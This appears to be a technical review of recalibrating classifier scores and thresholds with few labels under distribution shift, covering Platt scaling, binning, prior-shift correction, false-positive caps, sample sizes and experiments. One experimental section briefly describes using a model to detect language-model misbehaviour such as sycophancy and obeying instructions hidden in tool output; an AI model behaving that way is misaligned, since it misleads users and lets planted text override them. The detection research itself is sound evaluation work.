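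Temperature scaling cannot change a two-class decision at a threshold of 0.5, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, which stays at 0 when divided by the temperature T. In a network with a separate logit for each class, dividing them all by T doesn't change which is largest. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) therefore describes the method as accuracy-preserving. In the 20-case example, the best temperature is about 1.9, but the classifier still flags only four cases at 0.5 and F1 stays at 0.50.

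Machine-learning researchers often use temperature scaling by default, partly because of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In one of the paper's tests, on a network that sorts images into 100 classes, the method cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the paper assumes that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. The main fault in its networks was overconfidence, whereas a classifier at a new site may also need its scores shifted up or down.

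### Binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by score and gives every new case the share of positives in its bin, without assuming a particular curve. With four bins of five cases each, the example yields probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, from the lowest bin to the highest. A threshold of 0.5 then flags only the top five cases, because the positive at 0.378 shares a bin with three negatives. Cases in the same bin also become tied, which lowers AUROC from 0.83 to 0.81.

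Using fewer bins gives steadier estimates but groups together more cases that differ in risk. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) shows that, when each bin holds the same number of cases, the best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the number of calibration cases. With eight times as many cases, the best number of bins only about doubles.

Isotonic regression also chooses where the bins begin and end. It fits the step function with the smallest squared error, on the condition that the steps never go down as the score increases. To find it, one starts with each case as its own bin and merges neighbours whenever the lower-scoring bin has the higher share of positives. The 20 cases end up in six bins:

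| Old scores | Cases | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.668 to 0.731 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.378 to 0.599 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.250 to 0.310 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.119 to 0.198 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.039 to 0.091 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.009 to 0.029 | 5 | 0.00 |

The method assumes only that higher scores never mean lower risk, so it can correct distortions in the scores that Platt scaling can't. But it can go wrong with few labels. In the example, two positives are enough for it to treat every case with a score of 0.668 or more as certain to be positive. AUROC on the calibration set rises to 0.88, but only because merging gave wrongly ordered pairs the same score, so AUROC may not improve on new cases.

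Sun and colleagues simulated the trade-off between the two families of methods. Platt scaling's mean squared error was about a seventh of binning's when the true curve had the form that Platt scaling assumes, but more than four times binning's when it had a different form. More calibration cases reduce binning's error, but they can't remove the part of Platt scaling's error that comes from assuming the wrong form of curve.

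### When only the prevalence is known

A hospital may know roughly how common a disease is among its patients without having labels for individual cases. Under pure prior shift, that estimate is enough to recalibrate the classifier, because the log-odds correction depends only on the source and target prevalence.

If more than the prevalence has changed, the mean predicted probability can still differ from the target prevalence after this correction. For example, if the classifier in the 20-case example came from a source with a prevalence of 30%, correcting for a target prevalence of 40% would add only 0.44 to the log-odds. The mean probability would then be 0.29, not 0.40.

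Tasche describes the same problem in credit risk, where analysts often know the expected default rate of a new portfolio but not which borrowers will default. In an example with a source default rate of 1% and a target rate of 5%, the formula gave a mean predicted default probability of 6%. One remedy is to adjust the shift until the mean is exactly 5%. This is intercept-only recalibration using an outside figure instead of labels, so any error in that figure carries over to the predictions.

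Recalibrated probabilities can have the correct mean but the wrong spread. If the probabilities are right, they can be used to calculate the AUROC the classifier should have on the target. In Tasche's example, this implied AUROC was 0.93 after the adjusted shift, compared with 0.80 at the source. Tasche therefore proposes also fitting a slope, so that the mean equals the target prevalence and the implied AUROC equals the source AUROC. This needs no labels for individual target cases, but it is correct only if the classifier ranks target cases as accurately as it ranks source cases.

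### Estimating the prevalence without labels

If even the prevalence is unknown, the scores themselves may reveal it. An older method starts from the share of cases that the classifier flags, which is a mixture of true and false positives:

share flagged = sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

Solving for the target prevalence π gives

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

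For example, if sensitivity is 0.80, the false positive rate is 0.10 and the classifier flags 38% of cases at a new site, the estimated prevalence is (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 40%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores instead of the flags. Their method is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the missing labels and estimating the prevalence. Let π₀ be the source prevalence and πₜ the current estimate for the target, starting with π₀ itself. Each round has two steps:

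1. Correct the original score s of every case for the current prevalence: sₜ = (πₜ / π₀)s / [(πₜ / π₀)s + ((1 − πₜ) / (1 − π₀))(1 − s)]
2. Take the mean of the corrected scores as the new estimate: πₜ₊₁ = mean of sₜ

The rounds continue until the estimate stops changing. If the target has a smaller share of positives than the source, its scores are lower on average, which lowers the estimate. The lower estimate then lowers the corrected scores, which lowers the next estimate. Each round either increases the probability of the target scores under the model or leaves it unchanged. In one of the simulations by Saerens and colleagues, where the prevalence was 50% in training and 20% in the target, the average estimate was 21.4%.

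The method assumes that the source scores are reasonably well calibrated, that only the prevalence has changed, and that there are enough unlabelled cases. Saerens and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly when they applied the correction but the prevalence had not changed. They recommend first testing whether the new prevalence fits the scores significantly better than the old one. For two classes, the test compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

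This test can't detect that something other than prevalence has changed. In the 20-case example, again with a source prevalence of 30%, the EM estimate falls to 24% in the first round and 20% in the second, and settles at about 9%. The true prevalence is 40%, and even a handful of labels would reveal the mistake. The estimate is too low because the method treats low scores as a sign that positives are rare, but here the scores of the positives have dropped.

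### Capping the false-positive rate

The usual way to limit false alarms to 5%, as in the tests on malicious prompts, is to set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of the negative examples. *Information-Geometric Detection via Local SPD Structure Fields in the Time–Frequency Domain* uses this rule for a signal detector. Because the threshold comes from a finite sample, the study measures the actual false-alarm rate on a separate set of negatives.

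The percentile rule keeps the false positive rate within the limit only about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. The sample percentile is about as likely to fall below the true percentile as above it, and when it falls below, more future negatives will exceed the threshold than the limit allows.

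Their solution is to choose a higher-ranked negative as the threshold. Let α be the limit on the false-positive rate and n the number of negatives, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. If the classifier flags cases that score above the k-th negative, the rate exceeds α only when at least k of the n negatives lie below the true percentile. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the limit is at most

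v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The method takes the smallest k for which v(k) is below a tolerance, such as 5%. With 200 negatives and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 196th score. Only four of the 200 negatives may score above it, compared with ten under the percentile rule.

The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, but the negatives must be independent and come from the same population as future ones. It also lowers sensitivity. Limiting the false positive rate to 5%, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit, takes at least 59 negatives. With the same tolerance, the 12 negatives in the example can guarantee only a limit of about 22%, and only if the threshold is set at the highest negative score, 0.599. At that threshold, the classifier catches two of the eight positives.

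### Shrinking towards the source

With few labels, the fitted correction may be worse than no correction at all. A compromise is to apply only part of it, a practice known as shrinkage:

correction used = λ × fitted correction, where λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the fitted correction, and τ is the standard deviation of the true corrections at comparable sites. λ is close to 1 if sites differ a lot and the estimate is precise. It is close to 0 if sites hardly differ or the estimate is imprecise, and the source scores then barely change.

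In the 20-case example, the fitted shift of 1.18 has a standard error of about 0.58. If τ is 1, then λ is 0.75 and the shift becomes 0.88. The threshold that gives the fewest errors is then 0.29 on the old scores, between the refitted 0.24 and the original 0.5. With ten times as many cases in the same pattern, λ would be 0.97. However, τ has to come from earlier sites, so a site that differs from all of them will get too small a correction.

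Sun and colleagues also recalibrate the scores with plentiful source data, then use the target labels only to estimate the prevalence and correct for it. In a simulation with 1,000 source cases and 100 target cases, the mean squared error of the probabilities was 0.003, compared with 0.051 for binning with the target cases alone. However, only the prevalence differed between source and target in that simulation. If a new scanner had lowered every score, the prevalence estimate would still have been right, but it would not have shown how far the scores had dropped.

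## What can a small sample determine, and how precisely?

A few dozen labelled cases are enough to estimate roughly how far all the scores have shifted, because every label contributes to the same estimate. They are too few to estimate the true share of positives at each score, because a label provides little information about cases with very different scores.

### Estimating one number

An intercept correction makes the mean probability match the share of positives among k labelled cases. Suppose each case has a true probability p. By chance, the number of positives varies with a standard deviation of √(Σ p(1 − p)). Adding a small amount d to every logit changes the expected number of positives by d × Σ p(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the change per unit of d gives the standard error of the fitted intercept:

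SE ≈ 1 / √(k × mean of p(1 − p))

In *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) derive the same formula, and one for the slope, from general likelihood theory. In the earlier example with normally distributed logits (AUROC 0.92, prevalence 50%), the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.112.

| Labelled cases | SE of the intercept, in logits | SE of the slope |
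|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If every logit has dropped by 3, even 10 labels are useful, because the shift is more than three times the standard error of 0.94. At a threshold of 0.5, a correction that is off by one standard error gives an F1 of 0.79 or 0.83, depending on the direction of the error, compared with 0.47 before the correction and 0.84 with a perfect one. The standard error for 10 labels is rough, because the formula is a large-sample approximation.

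If the logits have dropped by only 0.3, 50 labels are too few to correct the scores, because the standard error is larger than the shift. Refitted scores would typically be further from the truth than the old ones. At 100 labels the standard error is about equal to the shift, and it takes about 400 to estimate the shift to within ±0.3 with 95% confidence.

Labels are most informative for cases with a probability near 0.5. A case with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum in the formula, while a case with a probability of 0.02 adds only 0.02, because its label is almost certain in advance. Each label therefore gives less information about the intercept when the classifier separates the classes well. Pavlou and colleagues found that, with the number of positives fixed, the intercept's standard error rises slightly as AUROC increases, while the slope's standard error falls.

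### Why a curve needs more labels

Platt scaling also fits a slope, and an error in the slope matters more the further a case is from the centre of the scores. With 50 labels in the same example, the standard error of a recalibrated logit is 0.42 for a case with a true probability of 0.5, but 0.74 for a case with a true probability of 0.1. For the second case, one standard error either way gives an estimated probability between 0.05 and 0.19. Fitting only an intercept would narrow that range to between 0.07 and 0.15, if the true slope is 1. Fitting a slope is therefore riskiest for users with very low or very high thresholds.

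Binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, so the estimate for each bin uses only the cases in that bin. If 50 labels are split into ten bins of five, the share of positives in a middle bin has a standard error of 0.22. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 cases per bin, or 1,000 in total.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how unreliable calibration curves from small samples can be. They took a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, and simulated outcomes as if its probabilities were exactly right. They drew 100 samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated in each sample, and plotted a calibration curve for each. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%.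 A hospital that saw only one of these curves could easily recalibrate a model that was already correctly calibrated.

### Why class counts matter more than the total

At a prevalence of 5%, a random sample of 25 cases contains no positives with probability 0.95²⁵, or 0.28, and exactly one with probability 0.36. A sample with no positives cannot be used to fit an intercept or estimate recall. A random sample needs 181 cases to have a 95% chance of containing at least five positives.

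The intercept is also less precise when positives are rare. The mean of p(1 − p) can't be larger than π(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, so at low prevalence the intercept's standard error is at least about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of positives. With five expected positives in a random sample, the standard error is at least 0.45, however many negatives the sample contains. If prevalence in the example drops from 50% to 5%, the standard error with 50 random labels rises from 0.42 to 0.79, and it would take about 175 labels to bring it back to 0.42.

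The same applies to measuring decisions at a fixed threshold. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) give formulas in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, where the precision of sensitivity depends on the number of positives and the precision of specificity on the number of negatives. They suggest aiming for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 at a prevalence of 5%, estimating specificity this precisely takes about 146 random cases, while estimating sensitivity takes about 4,900 because the sample needs 246 positives.

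### Random and stratified samples

One alternative is class-stratified sampling, which fixes the number of positives and negatives in advance, such as 25 of each. It makes sense when positives are available from another source, such as a register of confirmed diagnoses or a collection of known attacks. If the only way to find positives is to label random cases, finding 25 at a prevalence of 5% takes about 500 labels, so stratifying saves no labelling.

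A stratified sample has the wrong prevalence, so the fitted intercept is wrong too. The usual log-odds correction for a change in prevalence fixes this, using the sample's share of positives as the source prevalence. For a sample that is half positives and a target prevalence of 5%, the correction subtracts 2.94 from the intercept. If the logistic model fits, the slope needs no correction.

When the prevalence is known, a stratified sample can give a much more precise intercept than a random sample of the same size. In the example at 5% prevalence, the corrected intercept has a standard error of about 0.31 with 25 positives and 25 negatives, compared with 0.79 with 50 random cases. However, the correction depends on the assumed prevalence. If the developer assumes 5% and the true prevalence is 10%, every corrected logit is too low by 0.75.

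Stratifying doesn't bias sensitivity, specificity, AUROC or the threshold with the highest Youden's J, because none of these depend on prevalence. Precision, accuracy and F1 do, so a threshold chosen for F1 on a balanced sample would flag far too many cases at a site where positives are rare. To avoid this, each positive should have a weight of π divided by the share of positives in the sample, where π is the site's prevalence, and each negative a weight of (1 − π) divided by the share of negatives. For a balanced sample and a prevalence of 5%, the weights are 0.1 and 1.9.

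Choosing cases by score, for example by labelling more of those near the threshold, doesn't change the share of positives at any given score, so a correctly specified Platt fit needs no prevalence correction. But uncorrected sensitivity and specificity from such a sample would be biased.

### Why a chosen threshold looks better than it is

A threshold search picks the threshold that performed best on the calibration set. Its lead over other thresholds is partly real and partly luck, so measuring its performance on the same cases tends to overestimate how well it will do on new ones.

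A classifier with meaningless scores shows how large this effect can be. Its true J is 0 at every threshold, but its highest J in a sample of 10 positives and 10 negatives averages 0.23. With 50 of each, the average is still 0.12.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies of this questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression. A cutoff of 8 gave the highest J in the pooled data. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, from 100 to 1,000 participants, and chose the cutoff with the highest J in each sample. The chosen cutoffs varied around 8, and the sensitivity estimates at those cutoffs were too high on average, especially in small samples. The specificity estimates stayed within one percentage point of the true value, probably because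 they were based on the much larger group without major depression.

Levis and colleagues also report figures from an earlier study of the same kind, on a questionnaire for postnatal depression. With samples of 100 participants, the best cutoff ranged from 5 to 17, and estimated sensitivity was too high by an average of 7 percentage points. With samples of 1,000, the range was 8 to 13 and the average error was 1 point. All the samples in each study came from a single pool, so chance alone produced these differences. A different best cutoff at a new site may therefore be only noise. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 depression-screening studies. The median sample had 194 people, about 20 of them depressed, and 76% of the studies found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one.

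The F1 curve can be so flat near its peak that a small sample can't locate the maximum. In the normal example at 50% prevalence, every threshold from 0.28 to 0.56 has an F1 within 0.01 of the best. With 50 labels, F1 itself has a standard error of about 0.06, so the choice among these thresholds is almost random. The choice hardly affects F1, but it does affect who gets flagged, because sensitivity falls from 0.93 at 0.28 to 0.81 at 0.56.

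When positives are rare, the curve can also have a false peak at high scores. Lipton and colleagues proved that flagging every case is best for a classifier with no information, and this gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π) at a prevalence of π. But if the top-scoring case in a sample of k happens to be positive, flagging it alone gives 2 / (1 + kπ), which is higher whenever k is less than 1/π², or 400 cases at 5% prevalence. In a sample of 100 with five positives, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.095. Even when the classifier has no information, more than half of such samples have a threshold that flags 15 cases or fewer and gives a higher F1 by chance.

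A fair estimate of how well a chosen threshold performs requires either separate test cases or cross-validation that repeats the whole threshold search in every fold. With 50 labels, both leave few cases for choosing the threshold and few for testing it. Fitting a one-number correction is somewhat more stable than searching for a threshold, because it uses every label and not just the order of cases near the threshold.

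### The smallest sample that can guarantee a false-positive cap

Fifty-nine labelled negatives are the fewest that can guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, unless one assumes something about the shape of the score distribution. The safest threshold that a sample can supply is its highest negative score, with only cases above it flagged. This breaks the cap only if all n negatives fall below the true 95th percentile. Each one does so with probability 0.95, so the chance that they all do is 0.95ⁿ. This has to be no more than 0.05:

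n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

With 58 negatives the chance is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. By the same calculation, a cap of 1% requires 299 negatives. Looser requirements need fewer. *Tensor Neyman–Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a default cap of 10% with 90% confidence, for which 22 negatives are enough.

The minimum sample gives a valid threshold, but usually one that is stricter than necessary and so loses sensitivity. The next table uses the normal example again, and its last column shows sensitivity at the average false positive rate.

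| Negatives | Number that may score above the threshold | Average false positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 5% of them | 5.0% | 0.64 |

Cross-validation is no substitute for this rule. When Tong and colleagues set thresholds by averaging the false positive rate over five folds, only about half of the thresholds kept the rate within the cap, the same as without cross-validation.

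Under the same bound, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that a classifier misses at most 5% of positives requires 59 labelled positives. At a prevalence of 5%, that means labelling nearly 1,200 random cases. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) describe a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the class that matters most. They assume that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and calculate the threshold from the estimated means and covariance. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption holding in the tail of the distribution, where a small sample has almost no cases to check it.

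### How label requirements grow under shift

Theoretical results on sample size show how fast the number of labels must grow as the permitted error shrinks. These results depend heavily on the kind of shift allowed.

Sun and colleagues compare two ways of recalibrating when only the prevalence has changed. The first bins the target cases from scratch, and the number of target labels it needs grows as ε^(−3/2), where ε is the permitted mean squared error of the new probabilities. The second recalibrates on source data first and uses target labels only to estimate the prevalence, and the number it needs grows as 1/ε. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about 32 times as many target labels with the first method, but 10 times as many with the second.

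The result assumes plentiful labelled source data, continuous scores, and a true probability that never falls as the score rises and never jumps steeply. It also assumes pure prior shift, with both classes present in source and target. Under these assumptions, recalibration can achieve the same rate without labels on the target cases.

The theorem describes growth rates and is less useful for choosing a sample size. At a prevalence of 10% and 95% confidence, its guarantee holds only from about 1,560 target labels, but the composite method did well with 100 in the simulation described earlier. In that simulation, binning on the target alone had a mean squared error of 0.051. Almost all of that error (0.049) came from giving the same probability to cases with different risks, because the small target sample allowed only a few bins. Only 0.002 came from misestimating the bins' frequencies.

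Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that no amount of unlabelled target data can replace labels when the shift can take any form. They study classifiers that return a list of plausible classes for each case, with a separate threshold for each class. Each threshold must be set so that the list includes the true class in, say, 90% of that class's cases. Their proof constructs two targets with the same inputs but different labels in one region. The two targets need different thresholds, but it is impossible to tell them apart without labels.

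Estimating all K thresholds to within ε takes a number of labels per class that grows as ε⁻² × log K, and no method can do better in the worst case. This assumes independent labels, a fixed number from each class, and enough cases with scores near each threshold. The 1/ε rate from Sun and colleagues is consistent with ε⁻² because their ε is a squared error. In both results, as in the formula for the intercept, halving the error of a single estimate takes four times as many labels.

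Han and colleagues also calculate the smallest useful sample, using an argument like the one for 59 negatives. With 60 classes, at least 74 labels per class are needed for 95% confidence that every class reaches 90% coverage. In a test on recognising human actions from new people, thresholds set with this guarantee from 79 labels per class gave lists 4.4 times as long as those from ordinary thresholds. With 149 labels per class, the lists were still 2.25 times as long. The minimum is harder to meet with random sampling. In a simulation with 345 classes, some ten times as common as others, a random sample with enough labels per class on average still left 59% of the classes with too few for a usable threshold.

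Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, report results for image classifiers that are consistent with the impossibility result. They compared the thresholds that 1,000 classes needed on photographs with those the same classes needed on sketches. The rank correlation was only 0.09 to 0.20, though noise may partly explain this, since there were only about 50 sketches per class. Of the methods tested, only using labelled sketches from every class substantially improved results for the worst classes. The classifiers also ranked the true class poorly in those classes, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

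Labels are less necessary when something else is known about the target. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct a strong model using a weaker one that they assume is calibrated. In their example, the strong model gives half of the cases a probability of 10% and the other half 70%, an average of 40%, while the weaker model gives every case 50%. If the weaker model is right on average, the strong model's average is 10 percentage points too low. The smallest correction under squared error raises its probabilities to 20% and 80%. But this fixes only the average, much as a known prevalence would, and it relies on the weaker model still being calibrated on the target.

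### Checking calibration takes hundreds of cases

Showing that scores are well calibrated takes far more labels than correcting a large shift, because a correction is useful if it removes most of a large error, while a check has to rule out fairly small errors across the whole range of scores. In the normal example, 50 labels are enough to correct a shift of 3 logits by estimating the intercept, but estimating the slope to within 0.15 takes about 640.

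Riley and colleagues calculate that a validation study of the covid-19 model needs 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate, to estimate the calibration slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide. Estimating AUROC with an interval 0.1 wide takes only 347 patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports a similar difference for a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. With about 100 positives among 461 patients, the interval was 0.09 wide on average for AUROC but 0.46 wide for the slope. Doubling the sample narrowed the slope's interval only to 0.33. A study can therefore be large enough to confirm that a model ranks patients well but too small to test whether its probabilities are right.

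Older rules of thumb call for at least 100 positives and 100 negatives, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider these only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the scores are distributed. In simulations of the covid-19 model, observed risks at most points on the curve varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between samples with 100 positives, and by 5 to 15 points between samples of 949 patients. Increasing the sample to 2,137 patients reduced the variation only to 5 to 10 points, and they thought the larger sample would be hard to justify for that gain. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review in which just under half of external validations had fewer than 100 positives, the minimum under the older rules.

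## How much do a few labels recover in experiments?

A few labels recover most of the lost performance when a classifier still ranks cases well but its scores have become much too high or too low. They recover little when the ranking itself has worsened, and they can make performance worse when the old threshold was already about right. Some large gains are also misleading, because the refitted classifier does no better than one that gives every case the same answer.

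### Large gains from a few labels

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers yes/no questions about a text by giving a probability. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can detect misbehaviour by language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or obeying an instruction hidden in a tool's output. On 31 benchmarks, they asked Jev in nearly the same words whether each response showed the relevant behaviour. The median AUROC was 0.886.

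They then drew a few labelled items at random from each benchmark, fitted a threshold to them and measured F1 on the remaining items. They repeated this 200 times.

| Threshold | Median F1 | Benchmarks where flagging everything does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 8 of 31 |
| Fitted on 10 items | 0.793 | 4 of 31 |
| Fitted on 20 items | 0.797 | 4 of 31 |
| Fitted on 50 items | 0.803 | 2 of 26 |
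| Fitted on half of the items | 0.822 | 4 of 31 |
| Oracle | 0.849 | – |

Ten labels covered about 60% of the distance between the median F1 at 0.5 and at the oracle threshold. The next ten added almost nothing. (The row for 50 items leaves out the five smallest benchmarks, so it is not quite comparable.)

TypeSafe trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities, and it does so over all the benchmarks combined, where the mean score was 0.34 and the share of positives was 0.36. But within a single benchmark, the mean score typically differed from the share of positives by 0.125, and these errors cancelled out across benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore needed its own threshold.

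Much of the gain came from four benchmarks in which a fixed rule assigns the labels, for instance by searching the response for certain words. Jev ranked these responses very well, with a median AUROC of 0.963, but it seldom gave a score above 0.5, so F1 was 0.535. Using ten labels raised F1 to 0.829.

Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, found an even larger gain with classifiers that detect anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They trained one classifier on each of three English collections: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). They applied each classifier to the other two and averaged the results over the five emotions and three training runs.

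The XED classifier had a mean F1 of 0.023 on BRIGHTER with its own thresholds. Choosing a new threshold for each emotion on 115 labelled BRIGHTER texts raised its F1 to 0.562. A classifier trained on 2,763 BRIGHTER texts reached 0.702, so the new thresholds closed about 80% of the gap using 1/24 as many texts.

A classifier could achieve part of this gain without being able to rank texts. For example, surprise is present in 29% of the BRIGHTER test texts, so flagging every text for surprise would give an F1 of 0.45.

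### Gains that a constant answer would match

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained a logistic regression on the internal activations of a video-language model, which answers questions about videos. The regression estimates whether a clip is "ready", meaning that the footage so far contains the evidence needed for an answer. In the training data, 69% of clips were ready, compared with only 13% in OVO-Bench, a benchmark from another research group.

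The regression still ranked OVO-Bench clips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a regression trained on OVO-Bench itself. But it classified more than 99% of the clips as ready, so its accuracy was 13.8%.

Ben-Ami and colleagues then drew eight of the 42 OVO-Bench videos, refitted the threshold on them and tested it on the others, repeating this 200 times. The 42 videos contain 3,913 labelled clips, so eight videos provide about 750 labels on average, although clips from the same video are too alike to count as independent cases.

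The threshold was refitted in two ways, by maximising Youden's J and by adding a constant to every logit. The table gives the accuracy on OVO-Bench and three other targets.

| Target | Ready clips | Old threshold | Youden's J | Intercept shift | Oracle | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 69.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
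| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

These four are among seven tests in which 13% to 29% of the clips were ready. On average across the seven, the old threshold was 23 percentage points less accurate than the oracle threshold, and recalibrating with eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap.

As the last column shows, a rule that always answers "not ready" is about as accurate as the oracle threshold, which beat it by at most 2.8 points in any of the seven tests. On OVO-Bench the oracle threshold was slightly less accurate than the rule. A threshold above every score would have matched the rule, so the search for the best threshold presumably did not include one. Without the labels, the system would have answered too early almost every time, but knowing that most clips are not ready would have been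 enough to prevent this.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the regression's usefulness here. With an AUROC of 0.75 and so few ready clips, hardly any clip has more than a 50% chance of being ready, so calling nearly all of them "not ready" gives the fewest errors. The ranking can still be useful without a threshold, because a system can wait until a deadline and then give the answer it reached on the highest-scoring clip. In 24 of 26 configurations, mostly with regressions trained on the same benchmark, this gave more accurate answers than choosing the clip on which the model was most confident.

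The baseline in the Jev experiment was to answer "yes" every time, because this gives a high F1 when most cases are positive. On four benchmarks, a threshold fitted on half of the items did no better than this baseline.

| Benchmark | Positives | F1 at 0.5 | F1 refitted | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in reference letters | 30 of 43 | 0.125 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| Gender bias in workplace scenes | 37 of 44 | 0.318 | 0.880 | 0.914 |
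| Sycophantic answers | 123 of 150 | 0.640 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Unsupported claims in conversations | 139 of 148 | 0.841 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The rise from 0.125 to 0.817 for the reference letters shows only that the new threshold was low enough to flag nearly everything, even though it looks like one of the best results in the experiment.

### Refitting a threshold that was already good

Guo and colleagues call a benchmark's labels validated if they follow from known correct answers or if someone has measured how well they agree with human judgement. On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, fitting a threshold on ten items typically lowered F1 by 0.025, and fitting it on half of the items typically raised F1 by only 0.008.

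| Source of labels | Benchmarks | AUROC | F1 at 0.5 | F1, 10 labels | F1, half of the items | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.872 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Judged by a language model | 16 | 0.906 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.595 |
| Fixed rule | 4 | 0.963 | 0.535 | 0.829 | 0.906 | 0.597 |
| Known to be faulty | 3 | 0.540 | 0.640 | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.826 |

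(Every value after the second column is a median over benchmarks. The validated medians fall by more than 0.025 because the middle benchmark can differ from one column to the next.)

Validated labels in themselves are unlikely to make refitting harmful. On the benchmarks with validated labels, Jev's scores were already closer to the true frequencies, with a median calibration error of 0.114, compared with 0.243 on the rule-labelled benchmarks. The best threshold was typically 0.40, not far from the default of 0.5. Refitting therefore had little to gain, and the noise in a threshold fitted to only ten cases outweighed that gain. With only eight benchmarks, the small loss could also be chance.

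More labels did not eliminate the noise. On six of the 31 benchmarks, a threshold fitted on half of the items gave a lower F1 than a threshold of 0.5. The losses ranged from 0.013 to 0.156, with the largest on a privacy benchmark with 18 positives among 98 items, where F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.550. Half of that benchmark contains about nine positives, so one or two unusual cases can move the threshold a long way.

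Ben-Ami and colleagues saw the same thing in the other five of their twelve tests, where half the clips were ready. The old threshold was within 0.8 percentage points of the oracle threshold on average, and refitting it on eight videos made accuracy worse. They point out that a user may not know the prevalence at a new site, and so may not know whether refitting will help.

The calibration labels can help detect a shift. If the sample's average score is close to its share of positives, there is little evidence of a shift, and shrinkage keeps the threshold near its old value. If the classifier flags 99% of cases and only 13% are positive, a handful of labels is enough to show that it flags far too many.

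### Poor ranking limits what a threshold can do

Doctors can look for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five standard image networks on each of three public datasets and tested them on the other two, repeating everything with three random seeds. AUROC averaged 0.913 on new images from the training dataset and 0.702 on the other datasets.

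They had chosen each network's original threshold by maximising Youden's J on the source images. They refit it with the same rule on 10% of the target images (48 to 70 images), keeping the two classes in the same proportions. They then tested both thresholds on the other 90% and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
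| From the source | 0.726 | 0.506 | 0.593 | 0.616 |
| Refitted on 10% of the target | 0.609 | 0.670 | 0.643 | 0.639 |

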